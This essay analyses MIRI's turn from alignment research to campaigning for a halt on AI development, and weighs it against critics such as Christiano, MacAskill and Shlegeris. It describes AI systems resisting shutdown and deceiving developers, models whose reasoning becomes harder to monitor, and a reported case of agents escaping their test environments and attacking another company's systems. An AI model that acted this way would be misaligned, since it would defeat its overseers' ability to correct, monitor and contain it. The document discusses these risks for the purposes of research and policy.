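MIRI's argument requires only that an AI keep steering events towards a particular outcome, which the chess program Stockfish does without having feelings. When an opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish switches to another. MIRI thinks long and difficult tasks demand the same persistence because obstacles keep coming up. A company that trains AI to complete such tasks is therefore also training it to get round obstacles. A person who wants to switch the system off or change its goal is an obstacle too, since a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running.

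This would be harmless if developers could choose the goal, but Soares's comparison with evolution suggests that they can't. Yudkowsky tried to explain why in *AGI Ruin*. Training corrects a system's false beliefs about the world because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal if the system still behaves well on every training example. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only later, when the system is more capable or in an unfamiliar situation. He concluded that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour.

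Developers might look inside the system for signs of a bad goal. But if they train it until their detector finds none, they select partly for better goals and partly for bad goals that the detector misses. They might instead build a system that accepts being switched off, whatever its goal. MIRI tried to find a mathematical description of an agent that would neither resist a shutdown nor try to cause one, and failed. Yudkowsky compared the task to teaching a machine arithmetic and then getting it to accept one exception, that 222 plus 222 is 555. The exception might hold in training, but it would probably break when the machine was given very different sums.

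The best-known way to train AI to behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a system for answers that people are likely to rate highly. This method already encourages flattery, and MIRI expects it to fail completely once systems propose plans the raters cannot understand.

The evidence from evolution is thin. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is a single case, and many researchers think gradient descent differs from evolution in important ways. But the worry does not depend on the comparison. Patel reports that Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. That is much less pessimistic than MIRI, which is nearly certain of failure. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out the solution as they improve. MIRI considers this unsound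 because people would be relying on systems that nobody had yet aligned.

### One critical try

Engineers usually fail before they get complicated things right. Yudkowsky thinks that, with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas about alignment work. But once a system is capable of killing everyone, a failed attempt may be the last. He calls the first use of AI at this level the "first critical try", and most of the danger he describes comes from being unable to try again.

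Weaker systems offer only limited practice. MIRI compares testing them to giving a political candidate power in a board game, while the candidate knows you are watching, to learn whether they would abuse real power. Yudkowsky supposes that deceiving the developers is a typical problem of superintelligence, one that appears neither especially early nor especially late. About half of the other problems would then appear only after systems have started to deceive, when developers can no longer take good behaviour at face value. He presents his starting assumption as a guess, so the estimate is too rough to rely on heavily.

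Irving (2026) shares MIRI's worry, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and attacked another company's systems. This supports MIRI's claim that developers cannot reliably control what their systems pursue. But people found out, and the developers could still respond, so the incident was not a critical try. Soares told Exame that the companies' safety teams are like alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but does not make the potion of immortality work.

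Yudkowsky also argued that one careful developer could not avoid the danger by stopping. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. In 2022 he thought somebody would therefore have to use a powerful aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, though he said he did not recommend it. An AI weak enough to be harmless would be too weak to do this, so alignment researchers would have to make an immensely powerful system safe on the first try.

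A worldwide halt would serve the same purpose without such a system. *AGI Ruin* nearly rules this out. Yudkowsky wrote there that people can't just decide not to build AGI, and that restraint by the big developers would only delay the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the Earth. Nine months later, in TIME, he asked governments for something close to that worldwide stop.

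### Why MIRI did not ask for a bigger research effort

Yudkowsky did not think more funding would produce much more good alignment research. He expected a billion dollars to produce mostly noise, because the field attracted people who chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thought hiring famous scientists from elsewhere would not help much either, since they had usually made their names in fields where results come quickly and anybody can tell good work from bad.

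MIRI expects a well-funded crash programme to fail for a similar reason. Somebody would have to pick out the few real experts from a crowd of people with strong incentives to oversell their favourite proposals, and only an expert could do that. The programme's leaders would also have to be free to reject bad proposals, even if that meant rejecting all of them at first.

MIRI's best example of the industry's lack of seriousness is OpenAI's Superalignment team. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it admitted that its existing techniques would not work on superintelligence. Ten months later it disbanded the team after a series of resignations, and Jan Leike, who had led it, said the company had severely under-resourced the work. This is strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence about researchers at universities and nonprofits.

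Outsiders cannot easily check MIRI's verdict on the field. If very few people can recognise real progress, everyone else has to trust those who claim they can, and Yudkowsky's list gives the impression that he is nearly the only one. The shortage of such people would continue during a halt, because people do not learn to recognise good ideas just by having more time.

### A public that listened

Meanwhile, MIRI had become less pessimistic about governments. In its January 2024 update, it said it had once put much more hope in technical solutions because an enforced international agreement looked so difficult. It then lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and was encouraged by how people responded to its warnings.

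MIRI had evidence for this beyond the reaction to Yudkowsky's TIME article. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, had warned the public about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of others had signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Senators were soon taking notes on the subject, which MIRI would not have predicted at the start of 2023.

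Public interest then faded. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, people moved on and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Interest returned in September 2026, when employees of AI companies resigned or raised the alarm. Soares wrote that month that a weaker version of his view, that the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent, had become mainstream among AI researchers.

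Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that various officials in Washington share their concerns but can't solve the problem without many more officials in the United States and abroad. MIRI had partly allowed for this in 2024, when it hoped to lay groundwork for a time when policymakers were more frightened, perhaps after a major AI disaster that humanity survived. The events of 2023 were good evidence that governments would listen, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to a halt.

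### Comparing the odds

A small calculation shows how these claims fit together. The numbers are illustrative and are not MIRI's. Let h be the chance of a halt that lasts long enough to matter. Let r1 be the chance that somebody solves alignment in time if there is a halt, and r0 the chance if there is none. The overall chance of success is

P = h × r1 + (1 − h) × r0

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
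| Chance of a halt (h) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of solving alignment with a halt (r1) | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of solving alignment without one (r0) | 1% | 50% |
| Overall chance (P) | 1.95% | 51.5% |
| Points added to P by one more point of h | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Points added to P by one more point of r0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the pessimist's estimates, the chance of success is 1 percent through a halt (5 percent of 20 percent) and 0.95 percent without one (95 percent of 1 percent). This fits MIRI's 2024 ranking of its options.

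But an organisation deciding how to spend its next million dollars needs to know how much difference the money would make. One more percentage point of h adds only 0.19 points to the pessimist's overall chance of success, because most halts would end in failure anyway. One more point of r0 adds 0.95, because it helps in the 95 percent of cases where no halt happens. A point of h is therefore worth about 0.2 of a point of r0 to the pessimist and about 0.3 to the optimist. The optimist has more reason to want a halt, because the extra time raises the optimist's chance of success by 30 points, compared with 19 for the pessimist.

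The choice therefore depends on how far an organisation can raise each number, not on pessimism alone. In the pessimist's case, policy is the better use of money only if it raises h by more than five times as many points as research would raise r0.

That is less demanding than it sounds. Raising r0 from 1 to 2 percent means doubling the field's chance of success, while raising h from 5 to 6 percent means improving it by a fifth. If the same money would improve either number by a tenth, the pessimist would gain equally from both. The optimist would gain about thirty times as much from research, since a tenth of 50 percent is five percentage points. Pessimism helps MIRI's case indirectly, by making large gains in r0 hard to believe.

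MIRI also had reasons of its own to expect little from further research. Its largest programme had failed, and two years of searching had not produced a replacement. It also had a well-known spokesman and was willing to ask openly for a halt when others were not. A laboratory with a productive research team and no political contacts could accept the pessimist's numbers and still be right to carry on with research. MIRI's reasoning is weakest on its ability to influence governments. It knew roughly how little it could do for r0 from years of disappointing research, but it had almost no evidence about its political influence and had to guess what it could do for h.

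A person can want a slowdown without sharing MIRI's pessimism, as Paul Christiano does. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if development goes ahead as fast as possible, which is close to the optimist's r0. Christiano still wants companies to pause work on better algorithms at the frontier until their security and alignment methods are ready.

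The formula counts only whether somebody eventually solves alignment. If MIRI is right about the danger, a halt would also keep people alive while it lasted, a benefit the formula leaves out.

### The off switch

MIRI's fallback, the off switch, builds on the chip registry and monitored clusters that Bourgon proposed to the Senate. MIRI also wants governments to identify who is running frontier projects, prepare plans for a shutdown and set up a chain of command to carry it out. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls the off switch the top immediate priority for the international community.

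An off switch is easier to support than a ban because it has other uses. MIRI's examples are bots that spread false information during a public health emergency and AI systems that get stuck in loops with one another and slow down the internet. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent might still want a government to be able to deal with such problems. The off switch also raises the chance that a later decision to stop will produce a halt.

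Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, make a similar argument but disagree with Yudkowsky about tactics. Their company wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese leaders into a direct deal. The technology to verify such a deal does not yet exist, so the brothers want governments to prepare enforcement tools beforehand.

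An off switch only helps if people use it in time. MIRI thinks waiting to see what happens is probably not survivable, because nobody can predict the point of no return. Shutting AI down will also become more expensive as more of the economy depends on it. The off switch could save everyone if a serious but survivable accident comes first, but it will probably be too late if the first serious accident is the critical try.

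### What the extra time would be for

A halt that ended with nobody understanding alignment any better would only postpone the disaster. MIRI thinks the scientific consensus it requires could take several generations of researchers. More time also would not remove the need to succeed on the first critical try, which Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* would be a terrifying challenge even with no time limit. This is a reason to think r1 is well below 100 percent.

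According to a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky both think that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people. One possible method is uploading, which means copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Soares also favored enhancement because regulators, who may struggle to tell when it has become safe to resume work on AI, could much more easily judge whether an attempt to enhance a person had worked. Others at MIRI had varying degrees of hope in the idea.

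Readers of the update objected that enhancement is decades away. Nobody can image a brain in nearly enough detail to upload it, and breeding much cleverer people by selecting embryos would take generations, while MIRI expects dangerous AI within years. This objection rules out enhancement as an alternative to a halt, because researchers who have not yet been born cannot help with a problem due in ten years. But Soares and Yudkowsky also want a halt, which would remove that deadline.

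The halt might not last long enough. Even if doctors could select embryos for much higher intelligence tomorrow, the children would need about twenty-five years to grow up and learn the field. Governments would have to keep the agreement through many elections and changes of leadership, and secret improvements in chips or algorithms would make it easier to break. Suppose half of the pessimist's halts collapse before enhancement is ready. The useful value of h then falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance of success through a halt falls from 1 to 0.5 percent. That is about half the chance of success without a halt, so policy is no longer the plan more likely to succeed. Enhancement would have to raise r1 from 20 to 40 percent to make up for the loss.

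Specialised AI tools might shorten the wait by speeding up work on the brain. IBTimes UK reports that Soares would halt the training of general-purpose AI but wants researchers to pursue specialised uses such as cancer research. Governments could also fund enhancement research before any halt begins. A greatly enhanced person or an upload could be dangerous too, though probably less alien than an AI. If enhancement never works, MIRI would have to rely on several generations of ordinary researchers, which would take just as long.

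## The case for keeping technical research first

### Thiergart's dissent

In a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, agreed that MIRI could do some good in the short term by pushing for regulation. But she thought its comparative advantage over the medium to long term was research.

Thiergart wanted to turn MIRI's research away from its old programme and towards regulation, for instance by helping to develop safety standards, according to her footnote in MIRI's January 2024 update. A government that wants to restrict dangerous models needs a way to measure which ones are dangerous, and Thiergart thought it was an open question how to use such metrics to regulate scientifically. She wanted this work to be a priority for at least one or two years, with organisations outside the AI companies helping to produce the knowledge. She also asked for more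 staff to run experiments, and suggested that MIRI's experience with Agent Foundations could yield useful theory.

Thiergart also thought the world needed philosophical arguments for the public less than technical ones, ideally supported by experiments, for governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected to achieve more by persuading those companies and building a consensus among researchers than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

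Thiergart's argument does not depend on how hard alignment is. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could agree with her, because she was disputing what changes the minds of powerful people.

Bourgon printed the footnote without a rebuttal. In the discussion below the update, someone explaining MIRI's approach gave a partial answer, writing that policymakers struggle to judge technical arguments, or even to tell which famous AI scientist makes more sense. They can more easily find out that alignment is unsolved, that experts have not agreed on how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. If that is enough to justify a halt, MIRI does not need new experiments to make its case.

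MIRI adopted some of what Thiergart wanted when it set up its technical governance team with her as a member. But the Agent Foundations team, whose experience she had hoped to use, left a few months later.

Thiergart's case is strongest on standards, because a regulator can't write a rule until someone has done the technical work. It is weaker on experiments, because MIRI's 2017 programme, its main attempt at work closer to engineering, had largely failed, and the most capable models belong to companies that can hire far more experimental researchers than MIRI can. She has so far been right to expect little from governments in the short term, since they have not agreed to a halt, though MIRI had not predicted that they would.

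### What the pivot might cost

Other critics thought the pivot would do harm. One reader of the 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would probably gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research. Another said that by "giving up", MIRI had demoralised many young people who might have worked on the problem.

This complaint goes back to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), accepted the goal of maximising humanity's log odds of survival but found the slogan depressing, because it reminded him of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. It means that a player who is losing badly works out which unlikely cards could still win the game and plans for one of them to turn up. In the discussion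 that followed, Ladish wrote that a leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but did not know how large.

Several readers saw a danger in Ladish's alternative. Nobody can list the ways humanity might survive as a card player can list the cards in a deck. People who believe they have found the only way out may take reckless risks for it and ruin other chances they never noticed. One reader added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment, so the slogan would have to lead to many good plans to make up for a single bad one.

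MIRI has not told everyone else to stop doing research. One commenter explaining its outlook wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were discouraged because they had no promising direction of their own. The commenter still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing, and hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches. This view is hard to reconcile with MIRI's public message, because a student who hears that the field will almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time has less reason to join it.

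When readers raised the point in 2024, one who had also found MIRI's decision demoralising still defended it. The reader wrote that people should do what they think works, not something they think will fail but that might trick others into trying. The critics have no good answer to this, because if MIRI's leaders believed that research would fail, hiding that belief would have misled people who were choosing careers.

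Nobody has counted how many researchers MIRI has discouraged, and Yudkowsky has also recruited a good many. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also given grants for AI work, describes one example in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. About fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky decided to promote AI safety by writing a Harry Potter novel about clear reasoning. Alexander was among those who gently suggested he had better things to do, but hundreds of thousands of people read the novel. Alexander still meets MIT students who admit in private that it is why they work on AI safety. If he is right, one of Yudkowsky's greatest successes with a popular audience brought more people into technical research.

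The pivot might also deter donors. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, describes urging someone to fund AI safety who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled all charitable funding for the field. The potential donor was not persuaded, because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea and were annoyed to hear it. MacAskill tells this story in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He guesses that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was a big factor. He also worries that people will hear that only a ban can save them, decide that a ban will never happen and stop trying altogether.

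Clara Collier writes in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* that more mainstream safety organisations see MIRI's position as rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that nobody can implement and that would wreck the world economy if enacted.

Bensinger disagrees that one kind of work displaces the other. He doubts that campaigning for regulation does much damage to other safety work, unless that work involves risking the Earth by building superintelligence. He also thinks that dismissing a new proposal as unlikely makes it less likely. Many ideas look politically hopeless at first and then suddenly stop looking that way, and there is little downside to saying that a race to superintelligence is dangerous, even if one has no hope of stopping it. This answers Collier's objection better than MacAskill's, because MacAskill's donor had heard the message clearly and still kept the money.

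MIRI and its critics each claim to be more politically persuasive. Alexander once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of a group with an army of Harvard graduates, and it answered "moral clarity". Moderates think a cautious message keeps them on speaking terms with governments and companies, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages. A little evidence supports MIRI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate the danger, measured the TIME article's effect on readers and told MIRI that its numbers were "actually pretty good". But persuading readers is not enough to secure a treaty. Alexander was most interested in how major countries would come to agree on a ban, and found that the book mostly recommends ordinary politics, such as talking to people, protesting and voting. Transformer's *Book Review* complained that a book that should have been a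 wake-up call was "such a chore to read".

Another reader of the 2024 update worried that people would stop listening to MIRI if alignment seemed to go well for the next few years, even if the progress was an illusion that most of them could not recognise. They might then ignore its other warnings as well. The reply was that MIRI should say what it believes. If it turned out to be wrong about how hard alignment is, people ought to trust it less on other subjects too, and trust the organisations that had judged better.

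### Two early replies to Yudkowsky

MIRI's critics have said for years that it is wrong about how hard alignment is. Paul Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" (2022). He agreed with much of it, including that AI systems could well take power from humanity permanently and that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly conflated the need to succeed on that try with a different claim, that nobody can learn much about alignment beforehand.

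Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot by reproducing alignment failures in small models and trying to fix them, and by setting themselves targets for understanding a network's inner workings. But nothing forces a company to finish this work, because a system can be useful and profitable while the problem is still unsolved. In his view, that makes alignment much harder for institutions to handle, but not so much harder scientifically.

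He also expected AI to contribute to alignment research before it could overpower people. Checking research is usually easier than producing it, so researchers could use ideas from a system they did not fully trust. Yudkowsky doubts that people can check such ideas well enough. He thinks people already struggle to tell good alignment proposals from bad ones when humans write them.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest donor in 2020, replied to the "dignity" post in "Success without Dignity" (2023). He argued that humanity had a real chance of avoiding disaster even if it never became much more careful than it was then. In his scenario, companies build AI roughly as capable as people and use fairly simple precautions, such as more accurate feedback in training and having AI systems check one another. With some luck, these precautions are enough, and the companies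 then put huge numbers of copies of the AI to work on aligning the next generation. Karnofsky thought more effort would improve the odds, and he did not recommend relying on luck.

Christiano and Karnofsky thus agreed with MIRI that the industry was being careless. They disagreed about how much carelessness people could get away with.

Both replies need a period in which AI can do useful research but cannot yet take over. How long that period lasts depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. According to Bensinger, Christiano put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30 percent in 2018. Four years later he said he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost it.

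### The reviews of the 2025 book

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which used an office MIRI had helped set up. He thought the first two parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explained the danger to general readers better than anything else available, and he recommended the book even though he rejected its thesis.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Shlegeris has some sympathy with that claim, but his main complaint was that they often leave out the condition about methods. He argued that to make the claim without it, they need to show that no change likely to happen before superintelligence arrives will make enough difference, and they write almost nothing about this in the book. Shlegeris expects a lot to change. By the time anyone builds superintelligence, researchers may have worked for years with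 AI much stronger than today's, seen it do harm, and learned how to deal with it.

MacAskill similarly objects to asking whether people can align a superintelligence. He thinks they should ask whether they can align or control an AI slightly weaker than AGI, then whether they and that AI together can align AGI, and so on for more capable systems. He considers 1 to 40 percent a reasonable range for the risk of an AI takeover, and has given 1 to 10 percent as his own estimate. He favours "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways of slowing down when AI starts to speed up its own development.

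These estimates affect how a halt compares with research. In the formula from the previous section, each percentage point of h, the chance of a halt, adds r1 − r0 points to the overall chance of success. That gain can't exceed 1 − r0, which is roughly the risk without a halt. Somebody who puts that risk at 5 percent can therefore gain at most 0.05 points from each point of h, so MacAskill's other priorities are unsurprising. But in 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. For him the limit is about 0.35, well above the 0.19 that the illustrative pessimist gains, so a halt could be worth more to him than to the pessimist. If he still prefers smaller measures, the main reason must be that he thinks they are much easier to achieve.

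In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger compares a steadily improving AI to a general whose army gains one soldier a day. Gradual growth does not rule out a coup, because at some point the general becomes able to win one, and tests from before that day will not reliably show what he does afterwards. If the ruler can read the general's mind and stops him from thinking about coups while the army is small, that fix still has to hold when the army is large. An AI's mind also changes as the system becomes more capable. This is MIRI's main reason for thinking that success with present models will not carry over to more capable ones.

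Bensinger adds that today's fixes are shallow. Training rewards success and, he argues, tends to produce a mind with many conflicting drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. When a drive causes visible trouble, developers train until the trouble stops, without knowing what caused it. He gives the example of a model that researchers have painstakingly taught to behave but that misbehaves as soon as a user switches to Portuguese. A superintelligence would keep finding new options that nobody had trained it for. Bensinger claims that present research is insufficient for that problem, not that it is irrelevant.

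He does not think AI assistants will make the plan work. If companies race ahead, he expects people and AI below the superhuman level to make essentially no progress on alignment. A slightly superhuman AI might also be visibly stuck, mislead people by being confidently wrong, or understand that its goals differ from theirs and sabotage the work. He argues that an AI too weak to notice this difference is probably also too weak to do the research.

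MacAskill responded by asking how anyone could be so confident. If present work is merely insufficient, then more work, more time and help from better AI should make it less so. Companies might gain time through control measures, which aim to keep an AI from doing harm even if it has harmful goals, or by making deals with AI systems that have the wrong goals, though Bensinger expects an AI to break such deals as soon as it is strong enough. MacAskill could not see why only a worldwide moratorium would make a meaningful difference. He has the better argument, at least against a claim of near-certainty. Bensinger's link between noticing one's own goals and doing good research is, as he acknowledges, a guess. A system could be brilliant at a narrow kind of mathematics or debugging without having any plan of its own.

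Critics also disagree with MIRI about how suddenly the danger will arrive. In the book's story, an AI called Sable becomes much more capable when a company runs it on all its chips at once for sixteen hours. Alexander objected that, as far as he knew, no such technique exists, and that including it turned a story about many gradually improving AIs into one about a single AI that flips from safe to dangerous. He felt the authors had invented exactly the technology their argument needed. Bensinger replied that they had based the episode on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently made a similar jump on a set of reasoning puzzles. He added that Sable then gets stuck at about the human level and still wins.

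Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise treats the book's case as unproven. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* identifies one gap in the book's argument, which never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer then describes an Anthropic experiment that may count against his objection. When models grading transcripts were told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, they gave good grades about 74 percent of the time. When they were told that a good grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3 percent. The models had no memory of the earlier exercise.

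The models let the consequences change a judgement that should have depended on the transcripts, which is a weak form of wanting something. But a model might also pick up mercy from human writing. MIRI needs the stronger claim that models pursue a goal past one obstacle after another, as Stockfish does, and the experiment does not show this.

Part of the quarrel over the book was a misunderstanding. Bensinger at first thought MacAskill wanted to race to superintelligence without government interference. MacAskill answered that he supported monitoring computing power and thought the ability to slow down later would be extremely valuable. But he leans towards thinking that faster progress right now is mildly good, since it would spread the dangerous period over more years and alert society earlier. Bensinger said that agreement on such policies mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk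 was 20 to 50 percent or higher. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares could have built their book around the weaker claim, but chose the one that he and MacAskill reject.

### New evidence in 2026

Some of what both sides predicted has begun to happen. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated alignment researchers (AI systems that do alignment work) had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. Christiano, Karnofsky and MacAskill all want AI to help with this kind of work, so the result is good news for them.

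Ten successes is a small sample, though. If such systems could mitigate only three-quarters of all similar failures, they would still succeed on all ten about one time in eighteen. Someone also has to know about a failure before targeting it, and MIRI most fears failures that stay hidden until a system is strong enough to get away with them. It would probably call the ten successes more shallow patches. Critics can fairly reply that MIRI said people and weaker AI would make essentially no progress, and that it should say in advance what kind of progress would count.

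Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This is weak evidence for keeping technical research first, partly because Anthropic is assessing its own product, but mainly because MIRI could accept the rating too. Soares also thinks today's systems are too weak to destroy humanity, so both sides would roughly expect a low rating for one model.

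Such evidence should change people's views only slightly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model like this would earn a low rating 90 percent of the time if alignment is manageable and 70 percent of the time if it is as hard as MIRI believes. After a low rating, someone who started at 50 percent for "manageable" should move to 56 percent, and someone who started at 5 percent should move to about 6. To change many minds, a test would need a result that one side considers very unlikely.

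More worrying for the critics, OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. Models of this kind work through a problem in steps before answering, and developers read those steps for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The critics' plan depends on such checks, because people can climb MacAskill's ladder safely only if they know whether each AI is trustworthy before they let it help align the next one. If stronger models are harder to monitor, the ladder gets less safe towards the top. One model is not enough to show a trend, and developers may find other ways to check. But it was a bad time to lose visibility, because OpenAI's agents were attacking another company's systems without permission that same summer.

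The people closest to the work do not seem to think they have solved the problem. Bensinger cites Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who has put humanity's odds of survival anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. Christiano has no great confidence in any single current approach either. Their views are far from MIRI's near-certainty of failure, but still much too pessimistic to support the idea that research is going well enough to leave alone.

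Bensinger asks people who hope that AI will soon transform alignment research what result would convince them that the plan was not working, and whether that result would come early enough for governments to act. This is a good question, because each year that the transformation fails to happen, they can say "Maybe next year!" The same question applies to MIRI, which says it is waiting for a miracle but has not described one precisely enough for other people to recognise it.

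### What safety leaders would fund next

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees how the field should use its resources. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine were 70 percent or higher. The typical estimate was therefore much closer to Shlegeris's than to Yudkowsky's.

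Yet the respondents did not put technical research first either. The organisers asked each person to choose, from 14 kinds of work, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Among the 58 who answered, the top group included advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth.

These answers, from people who do not share MIRI's despair, may support its change of priorities less than they appear to. The question was about where to add resources, and someone who thinks technical research is the most important work might still choose advocacy because fewer people do it. The attendees also broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. If they are right, MIRI's critics have some reason to worry about anything that discourages new researchers.

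The sample has problems too. The organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic complained that they had encouraged attendees to read essays by prominent people in the field before polling them on the same subjects. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were most visible, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another critic said that several groups, including MIRI's circle, hold different views from the meeting's core, and doubted that a gathering of that size could represent the field's real intellectual leaders.

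Respondents rated areas of work from −2 (spend much less) to +2 (spend much more). They gave an average of +0.78 to preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship, and −0.14 to takeover by misaligned AI, the risk MIRI cares about most. That slight preference for spending less came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it by then leaned towards spending more.

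## The changes of course that AI developers promised in writing

Frontier developers think, as MIRI's critics do, that alignment research may succeed in time. They add that the people doing it need to build the most capable models themselves. Anthropic made the fullest version of this argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human ability, so researchers without such systems could not study them. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need access to them to prove it.

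Anthropic admitted that this approach has a drawback, because safety research at the frontier can speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research without releasing it. It released Claude once publicly available models were nearly as capable.

OpenAI took a similar position in its 2018 Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". MIRI has since adopted almost exactly the approach that OpenAI called insufficient. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI added that it wanted to release a series of gradually stronger systems and learn from how people used them, so that there would be as few situations as possible in which people have "one shot to get it right". MIRI thinks practice on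 weak systems cannot remove the most important of those situations, the first critical try.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still defends the approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

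If Mowshowitz is right, a careful developer at the frontier may be making things worse. It therefore matters what evidence would persuade a developer to change course, and several developers have described such evidence in writing.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided this range into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already mostly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, and so must not build one.

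Anthropic said that in the pessimistic scenario its role "will be" to gather as much evidence as possible that safety methods cannot prevent a catastrophe. It would then warn the world's institutions so that they could stop people from developing dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it said, its role "could" involve putting collective effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

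MIRI's view belongs in the near-pessimistic scenario, because its leaders think alignment is solvable in principle but not in the time available. For that scenario, Anthropic said only what its role could be. Its firmest promise is for a scenario in which alignment is impossible, which even MIRI does not believe.

Anthropic did not say what result would show that it was in either scenario, or who at the company would decide. It warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should therefore assume it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Anthropic has kept training stronger models in the more than three years since, so it evidently does not think this assumption requires it to stop.

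The evidence may also be hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model might pass every honesty test its developers can invent, including some that tempt it to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved, either because it is honest or because it recognises the tests. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with most methods and "merely very difficult" with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a network do.

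It expected the failure of its safety methods to be a key sign that the problem was unsolvable. But a method can fail for other reasons, as Soares recognised when MIRI's own programme failed. A company with many methods can nearly always blame a failure on the particular method and try another.

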